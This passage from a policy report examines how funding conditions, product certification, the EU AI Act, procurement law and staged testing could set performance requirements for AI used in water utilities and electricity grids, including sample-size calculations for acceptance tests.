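American water utilities have no equivalent of NERC, and a body that audited them would have far more operators to visit. NAWC (2026), an association of private water companies, counts 3,300 electric utilities in the United States and 52,000 community water systems, more than half of which have only a few hundred customers. A community water system supplies the same people all year, unlike the well at a campsite. EDGI's *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*, which analyses Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data from July 2025, gives a lower count of 49,138 community systems among 142,489 active public water systems of every kind.

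More than 97% of public water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, according to EPA's *Learn about Capacity Development*. A system that small may have only a few staff and no engineer. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA Office of Water’s Guidance* (2025) reports that some small municipalities struggle to submit two years of audited accounts, a common condition of federal funding. Small systems are unlikely to design their own test for an AI dosing model. Regulators already have a heavy workload; in 2022, EPA and its partners took informal enforcement action at 25,923 systems over drinking-water violations.

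The water sector has two ways to set requirements without relying on each utility to write its own. A funder can attach terms to its loans, and a state can restrict utilities to products that an independent laboratory has certified. Nobody has yet used either to set performance requirements for AI, but both already apply to towns without a purchasing department.

### How a funding condition gets from EPA to a supplier

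Much of the federal money for water projects goes through the State Revolving Funds (SRFs). EPA gives each state a grant, the state adds its own money, and utilities borrow from the fund. Their repayments pay for later loans. The 2021 infrastructure law added more than $43 billion to these funds for fiscal years 2022 to 2026.

Congress has set conditions on where products bought with this money are made. The 2014 American Iron and Steel rule requires iron and steel products to come from the United States. The Build America, Buy America Act (BABA), part of the 2021 law, added a similar requirement for construction materials and manufactured products. A manufactured product qualifies if it is made in the United States and domestic components make up more than 55% of its total component cost.

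*Build America, Buy America Act Implementation Procedures for EPA Office of Water* (Fox, 2022) lists chemical feed systems, instruments and SCADA systems (which staff use to monitor and control a plant) as manufactured products. Federal conditions therefore already apply to the equipment that would contain an AI component, although they concern only the equipment's origin. An AI service that a utility subscribes to online probably isn't a manufactured product.

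The condition passes through four agreements or documents:

1. **EPA to state.** EPA's regional office puts the condition in the grant agreement and checks that the state follows it.
2. **State to utility.** The state copies the condition into the loan agreement. A utility that breaks it may have to repay the loan early.
3. **Utility to contractor.** The utility puts the condition in its tender and its construction contract.
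4. **Contractor to manufacturer.** The contractor collects a signed letter from the manufacturer stating that the product complies.

The EPA supplies model wording for the loan agreement and the construction contract. The Georgia Environmental Finance Authority, for example, uses the EPA's loan wording in its agreements and requires the contract clause in construction contracts. A town without a specialist lawyer therefore doesn't have to draft the clause itself.

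The contract clause is also quite strong. The contractor promises that every product complies and accepts liability for the utility's losses, including lost funding, if one doesn't. The funder becomes a third-party beneficiary, so it can enforce the contract without having signed it, and the parties can't change the clause without the funder's written consent. NERC's auditors, by contrast, don't examine the terms of a grid operator's contracts.

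A utility can't avoid the Build America, Buy America (BABA) condition by paying for the non-compliant parts itself, because the condition covers the whole project. It also can't split a project into several contracts to avoid the condition. But BABA applies to State Revolving Fund (SRF) projects only up to the value of the federal grant, so a state can exempt projects that it funds beyond that amount, for instance from loan repayments. The iron and steel rule covers every SRF project because Congress wrote it into the water statutes. An AI condition would reach more utilities if Congress wrote it into those statutes too, but it would come too late for most of the money from the 2021 infrastructure law, since the last fiscal year of that funding, 2026, ended in September.

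### Letters and waivers

EPA's *Build America, Buy America Act (BABA) FAQs for Manufacturers* (2025) explains that the agency relies on manufacturers' letters to show that products comply with BABA. EPA doesn't test the products or keep a list of those that pass. Each letter names the project, the product and the place of manufacture, and a company representative signs it. If EPA finds that a manufacturer lied, it refers the case to its inspector general, who can pursue civil or criminal penalties. The utility remains responsible for compliance and must keep the letters, for at least three years under State Revolving Fund (SRF) rules.

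Products often pass through several companies. State of Oregon's *American Iron and Steel* describes two ways to certify such products. Either the final manufacturer vouches for the whole process, or each company certifies its own step. Certifying each step would suit AI better, because the firm that installs a dosing system often can't know how another company trained the model.

A manufacturer's letter is reasonable evidence of where its steel came from, because the manufacturer knows the source. For AI, a letter could cover the model version, the training data and the records the product keeps. The utility would still need a test on its own water, because the manufacturer doesn't know how the model will dose water from a river that wasn't in its training data. EPA also assesses compliance when a product is installed, and a supplier could replace the model a month later.

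A utility that can't find a compliant product can request a waiver on one of three grounds: the rule would be against the public interest, suitable products aren't available, or using them would raise the cost of the whole project by more than 25%. Manufacturers can't apply. Under the procedure in EPA's *American Iron and Steel Requirement*, the utility sends its request to the state, which reviews it and forwards it to EPA. EPA then posts the request for 15 days of public comment before responding. In February 2024, EPA turned down a waiver request from Oklahoma City for valves, pipes and fittings.

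The waiver process can be slow. One state told the inspector general that an iron and steel waiver took more than nine months. A manufacturer had said it could deliver the product in time, and EPA initially found that the project didn't qualify. The manufacturer then couldn't deliver, and the project missed its 2023 construction season.

The 25% threshold would suit AI poorly. A test that doubled the price of a $100,000 dosing model would add only 1% to the cost of a $10 million plant, so almost no utility could get a cost waiver. Drafters could instead measure the increase against the price of the AI component.

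EPA phased BABA in with a waiver for water projects whose planning had begun before 14 May 2022. Kramer (2026) announced in *Notice of Intent to Adjust the Amended Public Interest Waiver* that EPA now intends to close this waiver to new projects after 31 July 2027. Kramer's reasons are that fewer projects use it and compliant products have become easier to find. Suppliers may have responded to the condition, but the fall in use is weak evidence of that, because the waiver covers only projects with money from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and its use would have fallen anyway.

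The inspector general also found that state officials didn't know whether a utility that had already installed a non-compliant product had to remove it, pay a fine or just receive a warning. EPA rejected a recommendation to issue more guidance, arguing that this would usurp the states' responsibilities. A funding condition for AI could specify a simpler remedy by requiring the utility to switch the component off and run the plant without it until the supplier fixes the fault.

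### Certification by an independent laboratory

State drinking-water rules use outside testing, while BABA relies on the manufacturer's own statement. The standard NSF/ANSI/CAN 60 covers treatment chemicals, and NSF/ANSI/CAN 61 covers parts that touch the water, such as pipes, valves and tank coatings. Both limit the harmful substances that a product may add to drinking water. NSF, a standards and testing organisation, develops them, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that certify products.

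WaterWorld reports that Georgia requires an ANSI-approved certification programme or laboratory to certify these products. In practice, the manufacturer pays for the tests, and the certifier lists the product and allows it to carry a mark. The utility's staff only have to look for the mark. A manufacturer without the mark loses access to every utility in the state, a much bigger loss than a single contract.

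NSF surveyed state regulators and reports that 49 states have legislation, regulations or policies on each standard. That count includes a few states with weaker rules, such as Wyoming, which only recommends the standards. In the same survey, 44 states require certification by an accredited body for chemicals and 43 require it for components. NSF sells certification and benefits from wide adoption, but it lists the legal citation for most states, so readers can check those entries.

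This system took time and public money to build. EPA used to review water additives itself. In the 1980s it funded a group led by NSF to write the standards, then closed its own programme. Utah and Oregon had rules by 1989, many states followed in the 1990s, and Maine's rule dates from 2008.

Product certification could cover only part of an AI system's performance. One laboratory test of a valve can serve every town, because a valve that doesn't leach lead in one is unlikely to do so in the next, but a dosing model's accuracy depends on the local river. A laboratory could still check behaviour that should be the same everywhere. It could freeze a sensor reading to see whether the model keeps raising the dose, confirm that the product never exceeds a limit set by staff, and test the off switch. A small utility could then spend its limited time testing the model's accuracy on its own water.

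The standard would also have to define which changes to the model cancel the certificate. Otherwise a supplier could replace the certified model and keep the certificate.

### EPA's withdrawn cybersecurity rule

In March 2023, EPA tried to regulate cybersecurity at water utilities directly. States already inspect public water systems every few years in sanitary surveys, which cover things like wells, pumps and treatment. EPA issued a memo interpreting its existing regulations as requiring states to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology too, either in these surveys or through an equivalent process.

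Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memo in a federal appeals court in April. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, they argued that the memo was really a new rule and that EPA had skipped the required public notice. Water industry associations joined them. AWWA (2023) argued that the memo was also inconsistent with the process Congress had set up for cybersecurity. The political objection was to cost. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) says the mandate would have raised water prices in small and rural communities.

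The court suspended EPA's cybersecurity memo on 12 July, and EPA withdrew it in October, citing the litigation (Fox, 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*). The case shows that reinterpreting an old rule is risky, but it doesn't prove that EPA lacks the power to regulate cybersecurity, because the court never ruled on whether the memo was lawful. A memo that added AI to sanitary surveys would face the same objection. A formal rule would take longer and probably face the same opponents. Funding conditions are less exposed to such challenges because a utility agrees to them when it takes the money, although they are still subject to legal limits.

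The Safe Drinking Water Act still requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, and plan for them. The requirement doesn't specify what they must buy, and most systems are too small to be covered by it.

### The Unitronics attacks

About six weeks after EPA withdrew the memo, attackers took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. The device was a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps, made by the Israeli company Unitronics. CISA (2023) and its partners attributed the wider campaign against Unitronics controllers in several industries to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

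The attackers needed little skill. According to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), they probably got in because the controllers were connected to the internet and had poor passwords (the default was "1111").

A purchase specification could have excluded this defect with one sentence requiring that the controller not run until the installer has set a new password. Anyone could test that by unboxing the device and switching it on. The requirement would have been reasonable, since Unitronics removed the default password in a software update within weeks of the attack. The specification could also have required remote access to be off on delivery, but an installer might still have turned it on. Neither requirement would have helped with controllers that utilities already owned.

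Naming banned brands would have worked less well, because other companies may sell the same controllers under their own names. BABA would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because a foreign controller can be a component of a larger American-made control system, and the rule would have allowed an American controller with the password "1111".

The same approach would work for some AI defects. A utility could refuse any dosing product that keeps running on a frozen sensor reading, or that lets the supplier change the model without notice. A buyer can describe these faults in advance, just as it can describe a default password, but a model that performs badly in rare storms is harder to exclude.

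### What an AI equivalent would need

Some of the parts already exist:

| Needed | Already in place | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | AWWA and NSF write standards for the sector | One for AI that doses chemicals or runs pumps |
| A test laboratory | Accredited laboratories for chemicals and materials | A programme that tests AI with recorded and simulated plant data |
| A duty to buy certified products | State rules on standards 60 and 61; SRF loan terms | A rule or loan term that refers to an AI standard |
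| A funded programme | SRF loans, and grant money that states can set aside to help small systems | Money reserved for testing AI at each plant |
| A standards body with powers like NERC's | A bill in Congress | Enactment |

AWWA is the obvious candidate to write the standard, having issued its 200th in February 2026 (Water Finance & Management, 2026). The published AI policies of AWWA and WaterISAC don't help a utility decide whether to buy a dosing model, because they cover the organisations' own work. AWWA's policy (2024) sets rules for using AI to produce its articles and standards, and WaterISAC's *Responsible and Cautious AI Use Policy* (2026) covers staff tasks such as summarising documents.

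Other advice is more practical, but voluntary. Shay's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Water Operations* directs utilities to a report and a training course. Bochman's *AI Guardrails #1*, a paper from the engineering consultancy West Yost, argues that cybersecurity frameworks are necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can cause harm while working exactly as instructed and with authorised access. The paper covers generative AI and AI agents, but cybersecurity frameworks leave the same gap for conventional dosing models.

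Public utilities may also struggle to keep test data secret. In 2026, AI companies filed public records requests for water systems' operating data, and one asked for all of that year's SCADA logs. EPA advised utilities to consider the risks before releasing such data. A supplier could train its model on a town's logs obtained this way. A utility should therefore check which records its state exempts from disclosure before it plans a test on withheld data.

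The proposed standards body, the Water Risk and Resilience Organization, would write cybersecurity requirements for EPA's approval, much as NERC does for FERC. The requirements would apply to systems serving 3,300 people or more, which excludes most small systems, and would not address the accuracy of AI. LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB2594* shows that the bill to create the organization dates from April 2025 and follows an earlier version that failed to pass. It was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

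A broader water bill has moved faster. Committees in both chambers approved versions of the Water Resources Development Act in July, the House committee by 66 votes to 0, according to NGWA's *WRDA 2026 advances in both chambers* (2026). The Senate version would make cybersecurity training eligible for workforce grants and raise their authorised funding to $15 million a year, as WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* reports. The training might help staff question a supplier, but it wouldn't create a standard or a laboratory.

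A state could act sooner through its own loans. Suppose a town of 4,000 people borrows $6 million to rebuild its treatment plant, and the best bid includes AI that sets the coagulant dose. Before the town signs, the state adds a loan condition that the supplier must state in a letter the model version, the companies that worked on it and the range of water conditions in its training data. An engineer approved by the state then oversees shadow operation through at least one season of heavy rain, and the state withholds the final loan payment until the engineer reports. If the engineer costs $60,000, the test adds 1% to the project's cost. Neighbouring towns on the same river could share that cost by buying jointly.

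## Using the EU AI Act in a tender

European grid and water operators can refer to the EU AI Act, a general AI law, in their tenders. The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*. The relevant entry for grids and waterworks is Annex III, point 2, which covers AI intended as a *safety component* in supplying electricity or water, among other services.

The category is narrow, and most of the forecasting and optimisation tools that operators buy probably fall outside it. An operator therefore needs to work out what the Act already requires before it decides what to add by contract:

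1. Decide whether the product is a safety component.
2. Check whether a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity.
3. Find out when the duties start for this product.
4. Compare what the Act requires of the supplier and the operator with what the operator needs.
5. Put the difference in the tender, in a form that procurement law allows.

The main help with classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The Commission took comments until 23 June, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's help page still referred to a draft in early September, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the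 Act authoritatively.

The draft is also partly out of date, because in July the EU changed the Act's definition of a safety component through a law known as the Digital Omnibus.

### Is the system a safety component?

The infrastructure chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) sets a strict test. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. It can do this by detecting danger or a need for maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, reducing the consequences, or supervising another safety system. AI that only informs staff or improves efficiency doesn't qualify, and neither does AI used solely for cybersecurity.

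The amended Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers a component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety.

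The difference could decide how the Act treats a model that sets coagulant doses, like the one at South Korea's Hwaseong plant. The draft has no example of chemical dosing. A wrong dose is unlikely to damage the plant, so the Commission's physical-integrity test suggests that the model is not a safety component. But a wrong dose could let unsafe water through, which suggests that the model is a safety component under Article 6(1b), even if the supplier sells it only as a way to save chemicals. A European buyer would be wise to treat such a model as high-risk unless an independent safeguard would stop unsafe water before it reached customers.

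### Testing the line with paired examples

The draft lists products on each side of the line, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page repeats them. Several are very similar:

| AI product | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
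| Detects anomalies in grid data for staff to check | No | It only adds to staff's information |
| Warns the grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
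| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The first two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. The one in scope works by "supporting decision-making", while the one out of scope exists "to enrich the decision-making process". Both show unusual data to a person, who then decides what to do. The distinction would be clear if the out-of-scope tool only analysed past data to plan improvements, but the Commission's example also covers anomalies that staff check while they operate the grid.

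The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because a false alarm wouldn't cause an outage. This ignores missed alarms. Staff who come to rely on the tool may not switch loads in time if it fails to warn them. A pressure sensor can also only alert staff, yet it is in scope.

The imbalance forecast is the least convincing exclusion. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but considers the link to harm too indirect. That argument has weakened since July, because Article 6(1b) doesn't require the AI to protect anything. A supplier could still reply that reserve power would cover the error, but the operator can check that claim as in the TVA example.

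The Commission also excludes a road maintenance tool on the grounds that the infrastructure can function without it. But it includes a tool that spots heavy objects on weak bridges, while noting that the bridges can be managed without that tool too. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, just as an emergency stop button is a safety component even though the machine runs without it.

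Maintenance tools are similarly hard to classify. The draft counts detecting worn parts as a safety function, yet it excludes a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, because separate safety systems keep working.

The most useful question is probably whether something else would prevent the harm if the AI failed. The Commission tells readers to consider backup systems, which explains why it excludes the demand forecast and the pipeline tool. This doesn't explain why the pressure sensor is always in scope, since some water networks have relief valves or other sensors. If backups matter, the same product could also be high-risk at one utility but not at another, and a supplier usually can't tell which backups its customers have.

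These examples are too inconsistent for an operator to classify a product by finding the closest one. The operator should instead write down who or what acts on the product's output, how quickly, what happens if the output is wrong or missing, and which independent safeguard would catch the error. Two engineers could then each use this description to classify the product on their own. If they disagree, the operator has a good reason to ask for high-risk compliance anyway.

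### Has a member state designated the operator?

Under the draft, a safety component in infrastructure is high-risk only if a *critical entity* uses it. A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive because an incident there could seriously disrupt an essential service. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these organisations and must notify each one, so an operator doesn't have to decide for itself whether it is critical.

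The condition could exclude many small waterworks. If a large city's water company and a nearby town bought the same pressure-monitoring AI, the Act's high-risk duties might apply only to the city's purchase. That makes some sense for outages, since more people would lose water in the city, but less for faults that could injure people in either place.

The condition is also open to challenge. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and that definition covers assets and systems necessary for an essential service without mentioning designation. A court could therefore decide that a safety component at an undesignated utility is high-risk too. An undesignated operator can use the draft to plan, but it can't safely promise its board that the Act will never apply.

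### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start to apply on 2 August 2028.

AI systems already on the market or in service before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, if a system is intended for use by public authorities, the supplier and the operator must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A city department that runs a waterworks is very likely a public authority. The status of a city-owned company is less clear, so such a company should take legal advice or assume that the 2030 date applies.

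Suppose a private grid company with critical-entity status puts a high-risk anomaly detector into service in October 2027, under a ten-year contract. If the design never changes significantly, the Act's high-risk duties might never apply during the contract. If the company waited three months and bought a newly released product, the duties would apply from the first day. This gives suppliers a reason to close sales before December 2027.

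It is also hard to say when retraining changes a design significantly. The Act's recitals compare a significant change to a "substantial modification", defined partly as a change the supplier didn't plan for in its original compliance assessment. But an exempt product may never have had such an assessment. The contract can avoid disputes over this by listing the changes that end the exemption, such as a new model architecture, a new data source or a move from recommendations to automatic control.

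### What the supplier and the operator each owe

Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. In an infrastructure purchase, these are usually the supplier and the operator. Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties.

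| Subject | Supplier | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and testing | Manage risks throughout the product's life; test against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Monitor the product in use and tell the supplier about risks |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, suited to the place and setting (Article 10) | Ensure the same of any input data it controls |
| Documents | Keep technical documentation (Article 11); give the operator instructions that cover accuracy and known risks (Article 13) | Follow the instructions |
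| Logs | Build in automatic event records (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the product so that staff can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| Performance | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with backup plans where suitable (Article 15) | Suspend use if the product may present a serious risk |

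The operator must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

These duties cover much of what a control room needs, but they leave gaps. The Act doesn't set an accuracy figure, so "appropriate" could mean different things to a supplier and to a grid operator with little reserve power. Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The operator has a right to the instructions but no general right to the technical documentation, which the supplier prepares mainly for regulators.

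Technical standards should eventually make the requirements more precise, and a supplier that follows them will be presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they have published one standard, on suppliers' quality management, and that the rest are still in development. Two bidders who promise compliance today could therefore mean quite different levels of testing.

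### What a tender can add

A tender can require high-risk compliance without revealing that the operator is a critical entity. The European Commission explicitly suggests this, since an operator might want the same protection for commercial or security reasons. The designation is easier to conceal if operators without it also use the clause, because otherwise bidders could infer the designation from the tender.

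The operator can also apply the requirements to products outside the Act and bring the start date forward. One sentence could do both:

> The supplier shall meet Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act for this product from acceptance, whether or not the Act classifies it as high-risk.

That sentence needs an annex to be useful. For an imbalance forecast, the annex would state the largest error the operator can tolerate, the weather conditions the test data must include, and the documents the operator may inspect. Without these details, the supplier would only have to apply its own idea of "appropriate" earlier than the law requires.

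Operators should also describe the intended use precisely. Under the Act, the intended purpose depends on the supplier's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission warns that a buyer who changes a product's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. This could happen if a supplier describes an anomaly detector as a reporting tool and the operator uses it to decide when to shut down part of the grid.

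Under the Omnibus text, the original supplier would normally have to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. One line in a standard licence could therefore leave the operator with the provider's duties and no access to the model. The tender should name the intended use, require the supplier to include that use in the instructions, and rule out any licence term that contradicts it.

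### The limits that procurement law sets

The Utilities Directive (2014/25/EU) sets purchasing rules for many European operators. It covers public bodies, companies under public control, and private companies with special or exclusive rights, when they work in sectors such as energy and water. In 2026 and 2027 it applies to supply contracts and most service contracts worth at least €432,000 before VAT. The Commission can exempt activities that face enough competition, and has done so for electricity generation in several countries. Operators have more freedom with smaller or exempt purchases, although national rules may still apply.

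An operator can put an AI requirement in any of three places:

| Place in the tender | Effect | Example for a pressure-monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | A bid that doesn't meet it fails | The tool must raise an alarm when a sensor reading freezes |
| Award criterion | A better result earns more points | Fewer missed pressure drops on the operator's test data |
| Contract condition | The winner must do it during the contract | Give 30 days' notice before replacing the model |

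All three must relate to what the operator is buying. The operator can require logs from the pressure tool, but it can't give a bidder extra points for an ethics policy covering unrelated products. The directive's limits on naming brands and demanding particular certificates resemble those in the World Trade Organization's agreement. The requirements must also be proportionate. Demanding full high-risk documentation for a forecast that staff only glance at could exclude small suppliers for little benefit.

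Award criteria must also be verifiable. The leading case is *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), which arose from an Austrian government tender for electricity. The buyer gave 45% of the marks for renewable power but didn't ask for proof of where the power came from, and accepted that it couldn't check. The Court of Justice allowed the weighting but ruled against the criterion, because a buyer that doesn't intend to verify bidders' claims, and couldn't if it tried, doesn't treat bidders equally.

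The Austrian buyer also wrongly gave points for the amount of renewable power a bidder could supply beyond the buyer's expected consumption, which favoured large producers and had nothing to do with the contract. The court held that a buyer must cancel the tender if a legal review finds one of its criteria unlawful. The case concerned an older directive, but the Utilities Directive now requires buyers to make their criteria verifiable.

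In a tender for AI, it is risky to award points for "trustworthy design" or "commitment to the AI Act" unless the tender states what evidence earns them. Bidders' own accuracy figures are also a poor basis for points, because each bidder may have tested on different data. The operator can solve both problems by testing every bidder's system on the same data and publishing the scoring formula in advance.

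A substantial change to a signed contract can require a new tender, unless the original tender documents clearly provided for it. An operator that wants high-risk compliance by 2028, or a right to extend the tests to new model versions, should therefore include it in those documents.

The procurement rules may change. The Commission evaluated the procurement directives in 2025 and planned to propose a reform in 2026, with simpler procedures and a preference for European products in strategic sectors. Such a preference could affect a European supplier whose product runs on an American or Chinese model. The 2014 directive governs these tenders until a new law replaces it. An operator planning a purchase for 2028 or later should check the reform's progress.

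### The EU model clauses

Operators can draw on the updated model contractual clauses for buying AI that a Commission-supported network of public buyers published in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for other AI. The clauses are voluntary and meant for public organisations, but a private grid company could adapt them.

The high-risk version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises that the supplier makes to the buyer. An operator that receives poor instructions can then enforce the contract itself, even before December 2027, whereas under the Act alone it would mostly have to complain to an authority. For an operator buying an imbalance forecast, the high-risk version is a better starting point than the light version if a large error could threaten supply, even though the draft guidelines place that product outside the high-risk category.

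Both versions are attachments to a main contract. They leave out acceptance, payment, liability and intellectual property, so they don't give an operator the right to withhold payment after a failed test. The parties also have to fill in technical details such as the required level of accuracy.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol and a prominent critic of regulating AI through procurement, argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that procurement is a poor substitute for independent regulation. Public buyers often lack the technical skill to set and check requirements, so they depend on the companies they are supposed to control. They also want the product in service, which makes them less reliable judges of its safety. For example, if an operator doesn't know what accuracy figure to fill in on the model clauses, the supplier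 will suggest one, probably one the product already meets.

The best reply is that infrastructure operators can measure much of what they buy. A grid operator knows by the next day how far off its demand forecast was, whereas a ministry may have no agreed way to tell whether an AI system ranks benefit claims fairly. For products the Act does not cover, the realistic alternative to a contract clause is also often no AI-specific rule, rather than a better regulator.

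This reply works well for a national grid company with its own forecasting team. It is much less convincing for a small waterworks, which may have the data but nobody to analyse it. The buyer also still has an interest in a favourable result. Sharing an outside engineer, as neighbouring American towns could, would help with both problems, provided the engineer's fee doesn't depend on whether the product passes.

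## Writing the testing requirement

After deciding how large an error it can tolerate, an operator must decide how the supplier will show that the product stays within that limit. A single test is rarely enough, because a laboratory run can include a rare storm but not the operator's own data feeds, and a month of testing on those live feeds probably won't include such a storm. A contract can therefore set a sequence of tests and require the product to pass each one before starting the next.

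Before anyone can count failures, the contract has to define them. For a solar forecast, a failure could be an overestimate larger than the reserve power the operator holds. For a dosing model, it could be a dose outside the range that the plant's chemist would accept for that water.

| Stage | Purpose | Who runs it | Pass criterion | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier evidence | Rule out unsuitable products cheaply | Supplier; the operator checks it | Results from similar sites, with the model version, data and failures listed | Performance on this operator's system |
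| Factory test | Check functions before delivery | Supplier, with the operator watching | Every listed function works, including logs and the off switch | Accuracy on live data |
| Replay or simulator | Cover years of events quickly | Operator, on data withheld from the supplier | No more than a set number of failures | Conditions missing from the records or the simulator |
| Site acceptance test | Check the installed product with real feeds and screens | Operator and supplier together | Feeds, alarms and the switch to the fallback mode work on site | Performance over a season |
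| Shadow operation | Compare outputs with what happened | Operator | Failures and average error within limits over a fixed period | How staff act on the output |
| Limited service | See how staff use the tool while an error can do little harm | Operator | Results no worse than before; staff catch wrong outputs | Behaviour at full scale |
| Retest after an update | Check the changed product | Operator, with the supplier's help | The original limits, and no new failures on old cases | The new version's long-term reliability |

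Supplier evidence deserves less weight than bidders usually give it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that a development method that has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding next time, if the buyer knows nothing else. Eight successes out of eight still leave an estimated one in ten chance that the next product will fall short. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

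Replay works best for forecasts, because the records show what the right answer was. It is harder to use for recommendations, because the records don't show what would have happened if staff had followed them. A simulator can estimate that only if it responds to changes as the real plant would. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a simulator trained on one plant's records, and warns that its answers to what-if questions are learned associations, not proof of cause and effect. If staff at that plant had always added more chemical when the water was bad, such a simulator could learn to associate high doses with bad water, which would make it unreliable for testing a dosing model.

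### A shadow test already in use

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the country's east and south, includes a shadow stage in its procedures. Wind and solar farms can submit their own forecasts of what they will generate five minutes ahead, and AEMO can use these instead of its own when it instructs generators.

Under AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023), a farm's forecast first runs for at least eight weeks without affecting dispatch instructions. It must arrive at least ten seconds before the start of 95% of five-minute periods. AEMO then compares the forecast's errors with those of its own on two measures, and the farm's forecast must be no worse on either. After accepting the forecast, AEMO repeats the comparison every week. It goes back to its own forecast if the farm's has done worse over the past week, the past four weeks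 and the past eight. The control room can also drop a forecast immediately if it threatens the grid.

The existing forecast is a more practical pass mark than a fixed figure in megawatts, because both forecasts are judged on the same weather and the same growth in solar capacity. The pass mark also rises when the existing forecast improves. *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, published by the Australian electricity market analysis site WattClarity, reports that AEMO's own forecasts had improved by more than 10%. But a relative pass mark doesn't protect against both forecasts missing the same storm, so the contract also needs an absolute limit on large errors.

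The procedure's retest rule would be risky to copy into a contract. A forecast that fails can be retested every week, over a test window that grows to as much as 16 weeks. A slightly worse forecast will sometimes pass by luck, and weekly retests make that more likely. AEMO can accept this risk because it can always fall back on its own forecast. An operator that releases a large payment on the first pass should limit the number of attempts.

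### How many cases are enough

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, an operator that has seen no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* for small *p*.

To show that a tool fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the operator needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. A tool that advises every five minutes produces 288 cases a day, so the test takes 104 days. If the contract allows one failure, the test must be long enough that a tool with a failure rate *p* of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. That takes about 4.74/*p* cases, which is 47,400 cases or 165 days.

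| Failure rate to rule out | Failures allowed | Cases needed | Advice every five minutes | Advice every hour | Advice once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 10 days | 125 days | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 104 days | 3.4 years | 82 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 47,400 | 165 days | 5.4 years | 130 years |

Even the stricter rate, 1 failure in 10,000, allows ten or eleven failures a year in a tool that gives advice every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year.

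The longer test is just as strict about the failure rate and much fairer to a good product. A tool that fails only once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the contract's limit, has a 26% chance of failing the test that allows no failures, but only an 8% chance of failing the one that allows one. Statisticians call this chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and bidders will include it in their price.

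The operator has to set the number of allowed failures before the test starts. If it allows none, sees one and then extends the test, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

### Why the count flatters the product

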